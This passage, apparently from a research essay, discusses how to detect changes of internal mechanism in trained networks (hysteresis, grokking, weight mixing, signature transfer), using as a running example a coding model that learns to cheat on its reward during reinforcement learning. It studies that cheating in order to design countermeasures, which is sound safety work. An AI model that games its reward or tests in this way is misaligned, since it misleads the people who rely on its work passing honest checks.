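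Trained networks sometimes show hysteresis. In *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025), two-layer networks lost their accuracy abruptly as the penalty on large weights increased. The location of the break depended on whether each network started from the previous network's weights or from random ones, and near the break some randomly started networks collapsed while others stayed accurate. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025), however, found no hysteresis when researchers changed the weight of one term in the training objective halfway through training. The networks soon followed the same path as those trained with the final value throughout.

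Grokking provides a precedent for reversing a change of mechanism. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that a memorizing circuit becomes less efficient with every example it has to store, while a generalizing circuit does not. Training should therefore favor memorizing below a critical dataset size. The paper predicted that a network that had learned to generalize would stop generalizing if trained further on a small enough dataset. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that experiments confirmed this "ungrokking".

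For the coding model, the result of this test depends on the kind of boost. If the researcher plants fewer examples after reinforcement learning has made cheating common, the reward will keep it common, so a single mechanism can produce strong hysteresis. The KL penalty is a better dose to vary, because in the earlier idealized example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the final cheating rate from 96% to 13% wherever training begins. If the rate stays near 96% even after long training, the simple account of one mechanism is incomplete, and the researcher should compare models from the rising and falling runs at equal cheating rates.

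The most direct test is to transfer a signature and see whether the behavior changes with it. Gibson and colleagues copied an internal summary from a sequence produced by process B into a network processing a sequence from process A. The network then predicted the next state as if its sequence came from process B. For the coding model, the researcher would copy a high-dose signature into a low-dose model, or remove it there, and check whether cheating changes as expected.

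The copying experiment worked similarly in both memorizing circuits, although one used the frequencies of single states and the other used pairs. Two models can therefore share a component but produce it differently. A successful transfer in the coding model would support using a countermeasure that acts on that component, but it would be weaker evidence that both models start cheating for the same reason.

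Raventós and colleagues also used a test that needs no labeled signature. They mixed the weights of two networks in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. Mixing a network trained on unlimited rules with one trained on very many rules produced no barrier of higher loss, but mixing it with one trained on fewer than 8,192 rules produced much higher losses. A researcher could run the same test on coding models from either side of a break. A barrier would suggest that the models had learned different solutions. The absence of one would mean less, because models fine-tuned from the same base may stay close together whatever they learn.

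### Whether breaks are useful alarms

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* interprets abrupt transitions in alignment fine-tuning as signs that a model has moved from passively reproducing statistics to encoding and acting on information about itself. That interpretation goes well beyond the evidence, and the paper leaves its mathematical bounds for such fine-tuning as an open problem. The results of Gibson and colleagues are a better reason to take breaks seriously, since the sharp break in their sweep separated networks with different circuits. A researcher who ignored such a break would extrapolate from networks that use one circuit to networks that use another.

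There are also good reasons to be cautious about using breaks in the curve to detect a change of mechanism. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the sudden improvement in grokking comes from the gradual growth of a circuit and the later removal of the memorized solution, so its timing is a poor guide to when the mechanism changed. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the way performance is scored can create jumps by itself. Zhong and colleagues emphasize that a network's internal computation can change while its accuracy stays perfect, so tracking accuracy would miss the change.

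The alarm's usefulness also depends on the resources needed to check for a shift. Suppose a follow-up test would detect any shift and would use 10% of the resources that acting on a wrong conclusion would waste. The test is worth running whenever the probability of a shift exceeds 0.1. In the example with a starting probability of 0.3, the probability is still 0.18 without a break, so the test is worth running whether or not a break appears. The alarm would change the decision only if the test used between 18% and 43% of the resources that the mistake would waste.

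In safety research, a mistake could mean deploying a countermeasure that doesn't work, so the follow-up tests will often be worthwhile even if every curve is smooth. A break is most useful for deciding where to run them. The researcher can compare models just above and just below the break, and add a comparison at the lowest dose that yields enough cheating to study, in case the mechanism changed at a lower dose than the break.
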